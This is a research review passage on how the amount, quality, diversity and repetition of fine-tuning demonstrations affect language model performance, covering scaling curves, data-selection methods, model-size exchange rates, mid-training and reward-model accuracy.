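*Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (2023) trained Bloomz-7B1-mt, a multilingual model that already had some fine-tuning, on between 200,000 and 2 million Chinese demonstrations written by ChatGPT, which also scored the resulting models on 12 kinds of use. Mathematics and code improved up to about a million examples and then stalled, and open-ended generation also leveled off after a million. The paper suggests that the data for the harder tasks were too poor or that the model was too small. Its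 abstract draws a sharper contrast, reporting continuous improvement in open-ended generation and fairly flat curves for mathematics and code, which appears to reverse the finding on chat and mathematics.

The disagreement comes partly from the different ranges of dataset size. The smallest Chinese dataset was nearly twice the size of the largest that Dong and colleagues used, so the curves never overlap. A slow rise in chat ability after the first thousand examples is compatible with further improvement after 200,000. The example counts also aren't directly comparable. All 110,142 examples in GSM8K RFT taught the skill being tested, whereas the 2 million Chinese examples covered many uses, and only some taught mathematics.

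Errors in the training answers could also matter. In early 2023, ChatGPT was much better at writing than at mathematics, and a model that imitates unreliable solutions gains little from more of them. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lends this some support. It found that the quality of the model that wrote long mathematical solutions determined whether adding more of them kept helping. Finally, an answer key measures correctness more reliably than ChatGPT's scores do. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the full range, so their relative importance is uncertain.

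### Chat data from 100,000 to a million examples

A newer dataset, SynthQuestions, covers part of the range in which the Chinese curves stalled. It contains a million synthetic demonstrations and was introduced in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). For each demonstration, a Llama 3 model read a web document, described a person with a reason to ask about it, and wrote that person's question. From an article on thyroid samples, for example, it produced a medical researcher who wanted help designing a diagnostic test. The team trained Llama 3 8B on random subsets, starting at 100,000 examples and doubling each time, and on the full million.

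The AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 15.6% with 100,000 examples to about 19% with a million. Ten times the data multiplied the score by roughly 1.2, close to the factor for Llama 3 8B on Conifer, though that result used a different measure and far less data. The gain was about three points, and the final score has a standard error of more than one point.

Results for a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B, are less clear. Its win rate was 16.0% with 100,000 examples, 14.6% with 200,000 and 16.0% with 400,000. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 17.3% to 18.2%. Zhu and colleagues see a positive trend here too, but these differences are small enough to be noise. They did not test more than a million examples.

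Mathematics scores improved more than chat scores. Llama 3 8B solved 58.3% of GSM8K problems after training on 100,000 examples and 70.5% after a million. The dataset included questions based on documents about mathematics and code. Leaving those documents out of a 100,000-example set lowered the GSM8K score to 50.3% but barely changed the AlpacaEval score. So a large general dataset can keep improving a model's mathematics if enough of the data is relevant. Llama 3 8B was also a much stronger base model than Bloomz, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the data alone.

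Preference data improved chat more than additional demonstrations did. Zhu and colleagues took 100,000 of the prompts, had Llama 3 70B Instruct write five answers to each, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. Training the million-example model on these comparisons with DPO raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 19.2% to 33.8%, several times the gain from the last 900,000 demonstrations. On Arena Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the win rate rose from 15.4% to 24.8%. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect longer answers, since this win rate isn't adjusted for length. Still, the results suggest that chat ability can keep improving after the returns from demonstrations slow.

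### Software agents

Software agents, which find and fix faults in real code, gain the most from additional demonstrations. Each demonstration is a trajectory, a full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and edits on one problem. *SWE-Master* collected trajectories from two strong open models, kept only the successful ones, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to imitate them. It tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. An issue counts as resolved only if the corrected code passes all the tests for that issue.

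It's unclear how many distinct demonstrations produced the agent's rise from 6.2% to 57.8%. The paper plots results for up to 60,000 samples but lists only 12,567 trajectories after filtering. Training ran for five passes, which comes to about 63,000 samples if repeats are counted. If the 60,000 samples include these repeats, the flattening after 48,000 came near the end of the fourth pass and would reflect repetition more than the value of new examples. The starting score is also uncertain, because the paper's main results list 6.2% for the untrained model in OpenHands, a different agent program from the one used for the trained model.

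More training data also made the agent more efficient, cutting the average number of steps per issue from about 115 to 94. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of resolved issues from 57.8% to 61.4%, so the model could still improve after the flattening.

Other studies of software agents found no firm plateau. In *Skywork-SWE* (2025), the share of issues that a 32B model resolved rose logarithmically with the number of trajectories, up to at least 8,000. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reached 22.8% with 16,639 trajectories and reported no saturation, with larger gains for larger models. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a 14B model improved from 42.1% to 49.1% as the number of examples grew from 4,000 to 150,000, or about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase. The returns diminished, but the score was still rising at 150,000 examples.

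*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that performance grows roughly logarithmically, without saturating, for 32B and 72B models. It plots performance against training steps, so its curves don't isolate the effect of new examples. *SKT* (2026) varied the number of "skills" in the training pool, where a skill is a package of guidance an agent can consult for a task. As the pool grew to 2,000 skills, a 9B model's score for using them rose steadily from 55.2 to 72.5.

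Part of the early improvement in agents may come from learning a format, as in GSM8K. A model that has never used an agent program must first learn its commands and when to submit a solution, and a modest number of examples might be enough for that. The rise between 4,000 and 150,000 examples is harder to explain this way, because the model already resolved 42% of the issues with 4,000.

The table below compiles the main curves. Each range starts at the smallest training set, or at zero if the curve includes the untrained model.

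| Skill | Study | Range tested | Shape of curve | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Raghavendra and colleagues | 100 to 7,500 | Power law, still rising | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| Mathematics | Dong and colleagues | 430 to 110,142 solutions | Rising at all three model sizes | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| Multihop questions | Raghavendra and colleagues | 100 to 2,700 | Power law, still rising | Accuracy on 100 SubQA questions |
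| Coding | Raghavendra and colleagues | 100 to 10,000 | Power law, shallow for the stronger models | HumanEval+ |
| Coding | Dong and colleagues | 78 to 20,022 | Irregular at 7B and 13B, roughly logarithmic at 33B | HumanEval |
| Instruction following | Raghavendra and colleagues | 100 to 15,000 | Noisier power law, steeper with closely matched data | IFEval |
| General chat | Dong and colleagues | 336 to 86,060 | Fast rise to about 1,300, then slow | MT-Bench |
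| General chat | Zhu and colleagues | 100,000 to 1 million | Slow rise for Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Open-ended generation, mathematics and code | *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* | 200,000 to 2 million, all uses combined | Rise to about 1 million, then level | ChatGPT's scores |
| Fixing software | *SWE-Master* | 0 to 60,000, possibly counting repeats | Logarithmic, flattening after 48,000 | Issues resolved, SWE-bench Verified |
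| Fixing software | *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* | 4,000 to 150,000 | Diminishing returns, still rising | Issues resolved, SWE-bench |
| Using supplied guidance | *SKT* | 0 to 2,000 skills | Steady rise | SkillEval |

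## Quality, diversity and repetition of demonstrations

The number of examples in a dataset is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it. One of Alpaca's 52,002 demonstrations answers a request for a company logo with a placeholder meaning "no output", yet it counts as much toward the total as a careful explanation.

At least five properties affect what a demonstration contributes: whether its answer is correct, how difficult its task is, whether it extends the dataset to a new kind of task, whether it is redundant with existing examples, and how well it fits the model being trained. Fit varies between models because text that is probable under one base model can be improbable under another. These properties don't always go together. For example, a tenth correct solution to the same difficult problem can still be redundant. Researchers usually use "quality" to mean some mixture of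 correctness and difficulty.

### Keeping the best-rated examples

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) removed Alpaca's bad answers automatically by having ChatGPT score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, then fine-tuned LLaMA models on them with the same settings Alpaca's developers had used.

GPT-4 rated the models trained on filtered data above those trained on all of Alpaca on each of four test sets. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on filtered data won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Training on the filtered data also gave better results than training on 9,000 Alpaca examples chosen at random, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the smaller number.

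The 7B model scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, when trained on all of Alpaca (40.9%) than on the filtered data (38.8%). The filter removed 82% of examples overall and 88% of those that mentioned common programming languages, leaving only 85 of the latter. Chen and colleagues attributed the filtered model's lack of advantage in coding to this loss. Their filter rated each example separately, so it didn't account for gaps in the remaining dataset.

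### Deita's scores and diversity filter

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents Deita, a method that also considers how the chosen examples relate to one another. Deita uses two models, one to score complexity and one to score quality. To build the complexity scorer, the team took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, adding constraints or reasoning steps to make it more complex. ChatGPT then scored all six versions together, because it tended to give similar scores to examples it scored one at a time. The team trained a 7B LLaMA model to predict these scores. They built the quality scorer in the same way, except that ChatGPT improved the answers instead of making the instructions more complex.

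Deita multiplies the two scores for every example in a pool and sorts the pool by the result. It then works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one it has already chosen, until it has 6,000 or 10,000. It measures similarity by comparing the vectors that a LLaMA model produces for the two examples.

The data-selection method Deita selected 10,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000 demonstrations from well-regarded datasets. LLaMA 13B trained on these examples scored 6.60 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.03 when trained on 10,000 random ones. Vicuna, an assistant built on the same base model with 125,000 demonstrations, scored 6.39 on MT-Bench but outperformed the Deita-trained model on AlpacaEval, 82.1% to 78.0%.

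Some of the larger datasets that Deita beat were weak baselines. With Mistral 7B, 10,000 examples selected by Deita scored 7.32, while a released model trained on 200,000 demonstrations scored only 5.32. Liu and colleagues suspected that the released model was not its developers' best version. A random selection of 10,000 examples scored 5.89, which makes it the more useful comparison.

Filtering also helped more when the pool was noisier. Selecting 6,000 examples by quality score alone raised MT-Bench from 5.84 to 6.19 in the good pool, and from 4.93 to 5.67 in a noisier pool that included Alpaca. Hand-picking a small dataset did not guarantee a better score. LIMA's thousand demonstrations scored 4.29 with the same base model, well below 6,000 random examples from the good pool.

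### Holding quality fixed

Like LIMA's win over Alpaca, these results don't show how a larger dataset of equally good examples would perform, although they are often summarized as "quality beats quantity".

With 3,000 selected examples, Deita matched the performance of training on the full pool of 300,000. Performance rose further as the selection grew, then fell. Liu and colleagues concluded that only a limited share of the pool was good data. That may be right, but Deita chooses the highest-scoring examples first, so each larger selection has a lower average score. The curve therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of worse data.

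A fairer test is to draw random subsets of different sizes from one pool, which keeps their expected quality and mix of tasks the same. Chen and colleagues did this with their filtered data, drawing subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 from the 9,229 examples. About 6,000 were enough to match all of Alpaca. The full 9,229 gave the best results on all four test sets, so more good data still helped, even in the experiment best known for showing that less data can be better.

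Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison with much larger pools in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*. One pool, OpenHermes 2.5, has about a million demonstrations, and the other, the English part of WildChat, has more than 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They fine-tuned two base models on five random draws of 10,000 examples and on each whole pool. The scores below are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

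| Base model | Pool | 10,000 random examples, mean of five draws | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes 2.5 | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | WildChat | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | WildChat | 59.2% | 61.7% |

Using at least 44 times as many examples raised the average score in all four cases, but only by one to four points. The effect on individual skills varied widely. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3 rose from 57% to 73% with all of OpenHermes, while Qwen2, which was already much better at it, fell from 83% to 80%.

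In both experiments, as in the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, models trained on larger datasets also received more updates, so part of the gain could have come from longer training.

Xia and colleagues also tested six automatic methods for choosing 10,000 examples from these pools, and none was significantly better than random selection. They concluded that diversity matters more than quality, partly because some methods improved when their selections were spread across many clusters of similar examples. The largest improvement raised one method's average score with Llama 3 from 47.6% to 52.5%, still slightly below the random draws. This suggests that careless selection can reduce diversity, but not that deliberately adding diversity works better than random selection.

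Selection works better when the developer knows which skill the data should teach. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a base model's internal vectors to find the demonstrations most similar to sample questions from a target task. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set. The average score was 46.4 when they chose from 200,000 examples and 50.5 when they chose from 5.8 million. Random selection scored about 41 from either pool. A larger collection can therefore help even if the training set stays the same size, because it is more likely to contain examples that suit the task.

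### Coverage and depth

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, tried to measure properties of a dataset other than its size. They placed about 2 million demonstrations on a two-dimensional map, where examples with similar meanings lie close together, and divided the map into a grid of 500 by 500 cells. A dataset's coverage is the number of cells its examples occupy.

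Their second measure, depth, estimates how much a model can learn from one example. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a small random sample and recorded how far the model's loss fell on each remaining example. They divided this fall by the length of the answer and multiplied it by the number of skills the task required, according to an automatic labeling system. They then ranked each example against its neighbors on the map, because losses are generally higher in creative writing, for example, than in mathematics.

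To test the measures, the team built 36 datasets of 20,000 examples with different coverage and depth, fine-tuned a model on each, and fitted this equation:

$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{depth}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{coverage})$$

Here $L$ is the loss on held-out demonstrations, and the $\beta$ terms are fitted constants. Both measures predicted lower loss, and together they explained more than 70% of its variation. Every dataset had the same number of examples, so dataset size could not explain any of this variation. However, the held-out demonstrations came from the same collection as the training data, which favors datasets that cover more of that collection. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers.

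Wu and colleagues' selection method, Information Landscape Approximation, divides the map into one cell for each example wanted and takes the deepest example from each cell. They compared it with random selection and Deita for sets of 10,000 to 500,000 examples, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B. Models trained on its selections scored highest at each size on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard. Deita's advantage over random selection shrank as the sets grew and sometimes disappeared.

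The random curves are the most relevant to quantity, because their average depth hardly changed. They kept rising up to 500,000 examples as coverage increased. But on Arena Hard, some models trained on the entire collection did worse than those trained on smaller subsets, which the team attributed to redundant examples of low depth.

In mathematics, selecting examples better raised accuracy more than using five times as much data. The team trained a mathematics model on examples from a pool of about 650,000 and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. With random selection, accuracy was 56.4% for 20,000 examples, 59.1% for 50,000 and 58.6% for 100,000. With the team's selection method, it was 62.2%, 63.6% and 64.9% for the same numbers of examples.

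### Fit to the model

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict which datasets help. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets, and reported results mainly for ten of the base models. Most runs used 1,000 random examples.

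The best predictor was perplexity, which measures how surprising a base model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the base model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Datasets with lower perplexity generally produced larger gains. The length of the examples and their similarity in topic to the test were weaker predictors.

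This fits a result from Liu and colleagues, who found that choosing the most surprising examples gave an MT-Bench score of 4.06, compared with 5.84 for random ones. But the surprising examples mostly had very short answers, so perplexity may partly be a proxy for format. Low perplexity also can't be the whole explanation, since a model learns nothing from an answer it already predicts perfectly. And with only ten datasets, Harada and colleagues couldn't easily separate perplexity from the datasets' other differences.

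The effect of a dataset also varied between models, and two datasets that complemented each other in one base model could conflict in another. Alpaca and UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, generally helped more than LIMA's demonstrations. For three base models, training on 20,000 examples from a given dataset gave no consistent gain in accuracy over training on 1,000 random ones. Quality was fixed in this comparison, and the lack of a consistent gain may reflect how repetitive the existing datasets are.

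### Repeating a small dataset

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that repeating examples worked better than adding new ones for long demonstrations of reasoning, which is unexpected if similar examples are redundant. The researchers compared runs with the same number of updates, up to 51,200, and used one example per update. The longest runs could therefore make one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400. Each smaller dataset was a random subset of the next larger one, which kept the expected quality the same.

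The scores below are average accuracies on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows how often the Olmo model's top prediction matched the next token in its training answers.

| Passes × examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Training tokens predicted by Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 76% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 84% |
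| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 98% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 100% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 100% |

Repetition stopped helping once the models had nearly memorized their training answers. Olmo's accuracy then stayed level, while Qwen3-8B's declined. Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over the largest dataset, which did not favor repetition.

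Much of the benefit came from learning to finish answers. In 792 attempts at GPQA questions, Olmo finished 244 and got 105 right after one pass of training. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it finished 781 and got 317 right. Accuracy among finished attempts was similar, at 43% after one pass and 41% after 16. The model trained for one pass may have finished mainly the easier questions, so its reasoning was not necessarily as good. Even so, the results show that a low score can be due more to unfinished answers than to a lack of ability.

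Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The researchers trained Olmo separately on correct and incorrect solutions by Qwen3-8B. After 16 passes over 400 examples, Olmo scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME when trained on the incorrect solutions and 37.3% when trained on the correct ones. On the 2025 contest, it scored 33.3% and 34.2%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, so difficulty may have compensated for the errors.

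New examples could still add a lot when a capable model wrote them. After 16 passes over the data, Olmo's average accuracy rose from 26.1% with 400 solutions by Qwen3-8B to 35.5% with 1,600. With solutions by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, it rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%. Quadrupling the solutions also quadrupled the number of updates in both cases, so longer training alone doesn't explain the difference.

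The budget of 51,200 updates is small by the standards of released assistants. Olmo 3's developers made two passes over more than 2 million demonstrations, and this study did not test whether repeating a few thousand examples could replace training on that scale.

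## How the size of the base model changes the returns

A larger base model might need fewer demonstrations, because it already has more of the skill they are meant to teach. It might also gain more from each one, because it has more capacity to learn. Both can be true for the same pair of models. On the curves that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted for grade-school mathematics, Llama 3 8B needs about 2,400 examples to match what Llama 3 70B scores with 100, and the 70B model also gains more percentage points as the data grow.

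Whether extra data helps a small model more than a large one can also depend on the measure. Suppose it cuts the small model's error rate from 60% to 45% and the large model's from 20% to 15%. Both models make a quarter fewer errors, but the small one's accuracy rises by 15 points and the large one's by only five.

### Trading parameters for examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied model size and fine-tuning data together. They pretrained their own models at Google, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on English-German translation, English-Chinese translation and multilingual summarization. In some runs they updated every parameter, using 100,000 to 25 million examples. In others they used 8,000 to 100,000 examples and cheaper methods such as LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small number of added parameters.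 One equation fitted most of the results:

$$\hat{L}(X, D_f) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}\, D_f^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the predicted loss on test data, $D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $X$ is the other quantity the team varied, which could be the number of base model parameters, pretraining tokens or added parameters. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the loss falls as $X$ and $D_f$ grow, $A$ sets the overall scale, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $X$ and $D_f$ became.

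For English-German translation with every parameter updated, the exponent is 0.52 for model size and 0.15 for data. Doubling the model multiplies the loss above $E$ by $2^{-0.52}$, or about 0.70, while doubling the data multiplies it by $2^{-0.15}$, or about 0.90. Matching the effect of doubling the model would take $2^{0.52/0.15}$, or about 11, times as much data. A 1B model would therefore need about 4.4 million examples to match a 2B model trained on 400,000.

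The last column below repeats this calculation for the other tasks and for LoRA.

| Task | Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Data growth equal to doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | All parameters | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11× |
| English-Chinese | All parameters | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5× |
| Summarization | All parameters | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7× |
| English-German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22× |
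| English-Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400× |
| Summarization | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13× |

A larger model helped more than a proportional increase in fine-tuning data in every setting. It also helped more than a proportional increase in pretraining data, which is the comparison Zhang and colleagues emphasize. The figure of 5,400 is not a usable exchange rate, because the data exponent is so close to zero that a small error in it greatly changes the result. An exponent of 0.035, for example, would give about 460. The fitted law also predicted the 16B model's results poorly in that setting, partly because that model's pretraining had been unstable.

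These exchange rates don't account for cost. A developer pays for a demonstration once, whereas a model with twice the parameters needs roughly twice the computation for every answer it gives. Translation and summarization have a narrower range of acceptable answers than open-ended chat, and the team cautioned that the law might not apply to more creative tasks.

Whether model size changes the return to data depends on the form of the equation. Because the two terms are multiplied, extra data removes the same fraction of the remaining loss at every model size, which is a smaller absolute amount for a larger model. If the terms were added, as in $A/X^{\alpha} + B/D_f^{\beta} + E$, extra data would lower the loss by the same absolute amount at every size. In tests that varied model size, using results left out of the fitting, the multiplicative form had the lower average error on the two translation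 tasks and the additive form was slightly better on summarization, so the evidence for either form is weak.

A recent experiment with stronger base models suggests that adding data lowers the loss by about the same fraction regardless of model size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations came from customer tasks at Baseten, the AI company where the three researchers work. Tripling the data lowered the loss by about 20% on the leasing dataset and about 8% on the security dataset, with little difference between model sizes. If the loss could fall to zero, those reductions would correspond to data exponents of about 0.20 and 0.08, close to the range that Zhang and colleagues found when updating every parameter.

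In this experiment, the return to more data depended mostly on the dataset. But the test was small, covering a threefold range of data and three similar model sizes, and it measured loss rather than the quality of answers. Elsewhere in the study, lower loss went with answers that were judged better when the model, dataset and training method stayed the same, but loss was not a reliable guide to answer quality across model families.

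Parameter counts are also harder to compare than they used to be, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned one with 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion active at a time, and its loss matched that of an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion. For this model and two larger ones, the best simple estimate of the equivalent size was the geometric mean of the total and active counts, which is about 10 billion for the 30.5-billion-parameter model.

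### When a few labels are enough

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested more directly whether a larger model needs fewer examples. They turned MMLU questions into a binary classification task and trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on different numbers of correct labels. Training on 256 or 1,024 labels drew out most of the 70B model's knowledge but did not reliably do so for the 8B model.

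As with LIMA, there were too few examples to teach the facts being tested, so fine-tuning must mostly have taught the model to report what it had learned in pretraining. If so, a larger model needs fewer labels because it has less of the task left to learn.

GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. This is little evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI had already post-trained the model and it could answer through its existing output layer, while the Llama models had to learn a new one from random starting values. Mallen and Belrose describe their evidence on size as weak, and results from two Llama models on one task can't establish a trend.

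Model size also affected which labels were worth buying. The researchers had an older model produce labels that were right 70.2% of the time and assumed that each cost a tenth as much as a correct one. The smaller the model, the greater the advantage of spending a fixed budget on many cheap labels instead of a few correct ones. A small model needs enough examples to learn what the task is, and even unreliable labels help with that.

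On a narrow task, data can make up for a large difference in model size. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information. With a quarter of the training data, the model was already competitive with Qwen3.6 35B, and the rest added only modest gains. An assistant has to do thousands of such tasks, so making up for size on all of them would take much more data.

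### Room for more kinds of task

The case that larger models gain more from extra data is clearest when the data add variety. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of the T5 model, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks from Google's set of 1,836 language tasks written as instructions, and on the full set.

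Every selection included the same eight tasks, so the team could check how well a model kept a skill as the number of tasks grew. Scores on those eight peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell. With larger models, the scores peaked at a higher number of tasks and fell less, as one would expect if the tasks compete for limited capacity.

The models' scores on MMLU, which is not in the collection, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Four of the five models were still improving at the full set, and only the smallest peaked earlier. Longpre and colleagues warned against assuming that more tasks would help, because tasks from some sources contributed much more than others. T5 is far weaker than current base models, so an 8B model today may benefit from many more tasks than an 11B model did then.

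### The same demonstrations on four base models

Parameter count is only a rough guide to what a base model can do. Lambert and colleagues trained four base models on the full set of Tülu 3 demonstrations and tested them on GSM8K and the harder problems of MATH. Two were Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The other two were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, equal in parameter count, but Alibaba had pretrained one on additional mathematics.

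| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2% | 91.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| MATH | 31.5% | 53.7% | 49.4% | 56.4% |

Moving from the 8B Llama to the 70B added about 15 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH. Pretraining on more mathematics added about seven points on each test with no increase in size, and the Qwen mathematics model scored higher on MATH than the 70B Llama, which has ten times as many parameters. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between their two 32B Qwen models.

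The table gives only each model's final score, so it doesn't show how much the demonstrations added. The Qwen models may have started so far ahead on MATH that they gained less from the Tülu 3 data than the Llama models did. Measuring the gains would require each model's score before training on the demonstrations and its scores after training on several different amounts of them.

### Instruction data inside pretraining

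The starting point for fine-tuning has become harder to interpret because many base models have already been trained on instructions and answers. Developers often add a phase called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual mix as general text and more specialized material, often including code, mathematics and data in instruction format. If a developer then fine-tunes on 1,000 demonstrations, these add to any instruction data the model was trained on in mid-training.

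*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) isolates the effect in a model with 1.9 billion parameters. The developers continued pretraining from the same partly trained model in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each. Both runs used natural text with a high share of books, papers and encyclopedias, and the only difference was that instruction data made up 7% of the second mixture.

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
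|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.8% | 59.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 12.8% | 28.9% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.2% | 18.3% |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 63.2% | 57.8% |

The mathematics score more than doubled before any post-training. Some of the increase may come from learning how to answer test questions rather than from better reasoning. The developers ran the experiment partly to show how far instruction data can inflate a base model's scores. Either way, a data curve for the second model would start much higher, and that model would gain less from the first few hundred demonstrations.

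*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns ordinary web documents into instructions with answers, about three pairs per document. The pipeline produced roughly 300 billion tokens from one collection, and the researchers pretrained 1.8B-parameter models on these pairs instead of the original documents. Counting only the demonstrations used in post-training would miss nearly all the instruction data such a model has learned from.

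Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, give a formula for a shifted starting point. They fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples of translation, summarization or mixed instructions. On a logarithmic plot, the loss often fell slowly at first and then more steeply, which an ordinary power law can't reproduce. They added one term for what the model had learned beforehand:

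$$\hat{L}(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $D_l$ is the "pre-learned data size", $B$ scales the initial loss, and $\beta$ and $E$ have the same roles as before. The typical error of the fit fell from 0.036 with the ordinary law to 0.007 with this one.

Before fine-tuning, the loss above $E$ is $B/D_l$, so a model with a larger $D_l$ starts with a lower loss. To halve the loss above $E$, $D^{\beta}$ must equal $D_l$, which takes $D_l^{1/\beta}$ examples. The invented figures below compare two models that differ only in $D_l$, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $B = 10$.

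| Fine-tuning examples | Loss above E, $D_l$ = 10 | Loss above E, $D_l$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

A hundred examples halve the loss of the model with less prior learning, but they barely change the loss of the model with more, which needs 10,000 examples to halve it. An experimenter who stopped at a few hundred examples might conclude that the model with more prior learning had reached a plateau, when most of its improvement was still to come.

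In this formula, the head start almost disappears after a million examples. Real base models also differ in $B$, $\beta$ and $E$, so an advantage from pretraining could last. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) notes that in earlier work, models pretrained on instructions stayed ahead after instruction tuning. It adds that the earlier work did not test whether the lead survives heavy training on reasoning followed by reinforcement learning.

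*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that the longer a model's first stage of pretraining, the less it gained from additional data in a second stage. The researchers suggest that heavily trained models may be harder to optimize. If so, a flat curve would not prove that a model had already learned what the new data contain. The study covered continued pretraining and the enlargement of existing models, so it is unclear how strongly this applies to demonstrations.

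## How reward models improve with more comparisons and more parameters

In RLHF, comparisons affect the assistant only through the reward model, so the first thing more comparisons can improve is the reward model's accuracy. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tracked this accuracy in *LLAMA 2*. Meta collected new comparisons every week, about 1.4 million in all, and the team trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of them. Accuracy generally rose with more data, and larger models were more accurate when trained on a similar amount. Accuracy had not leveled off with the data available.

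As the dataset grew, Meta added comparisons of answers from its latest assistants. The test set combined examples held out from every weekly batch, so a reward model trained only on the early weeks was probably tested partly on answers from later assistants that were absent from its training data. Some of the rise may therefore come from having more recent data, not just more of it.

### Close calls and noisy labels

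Meta's labelers also recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and each did much better on comparisons where the labeler had a strong preference.

| Labeler's view of the chosen answer | Safety model, safety pairs | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
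| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

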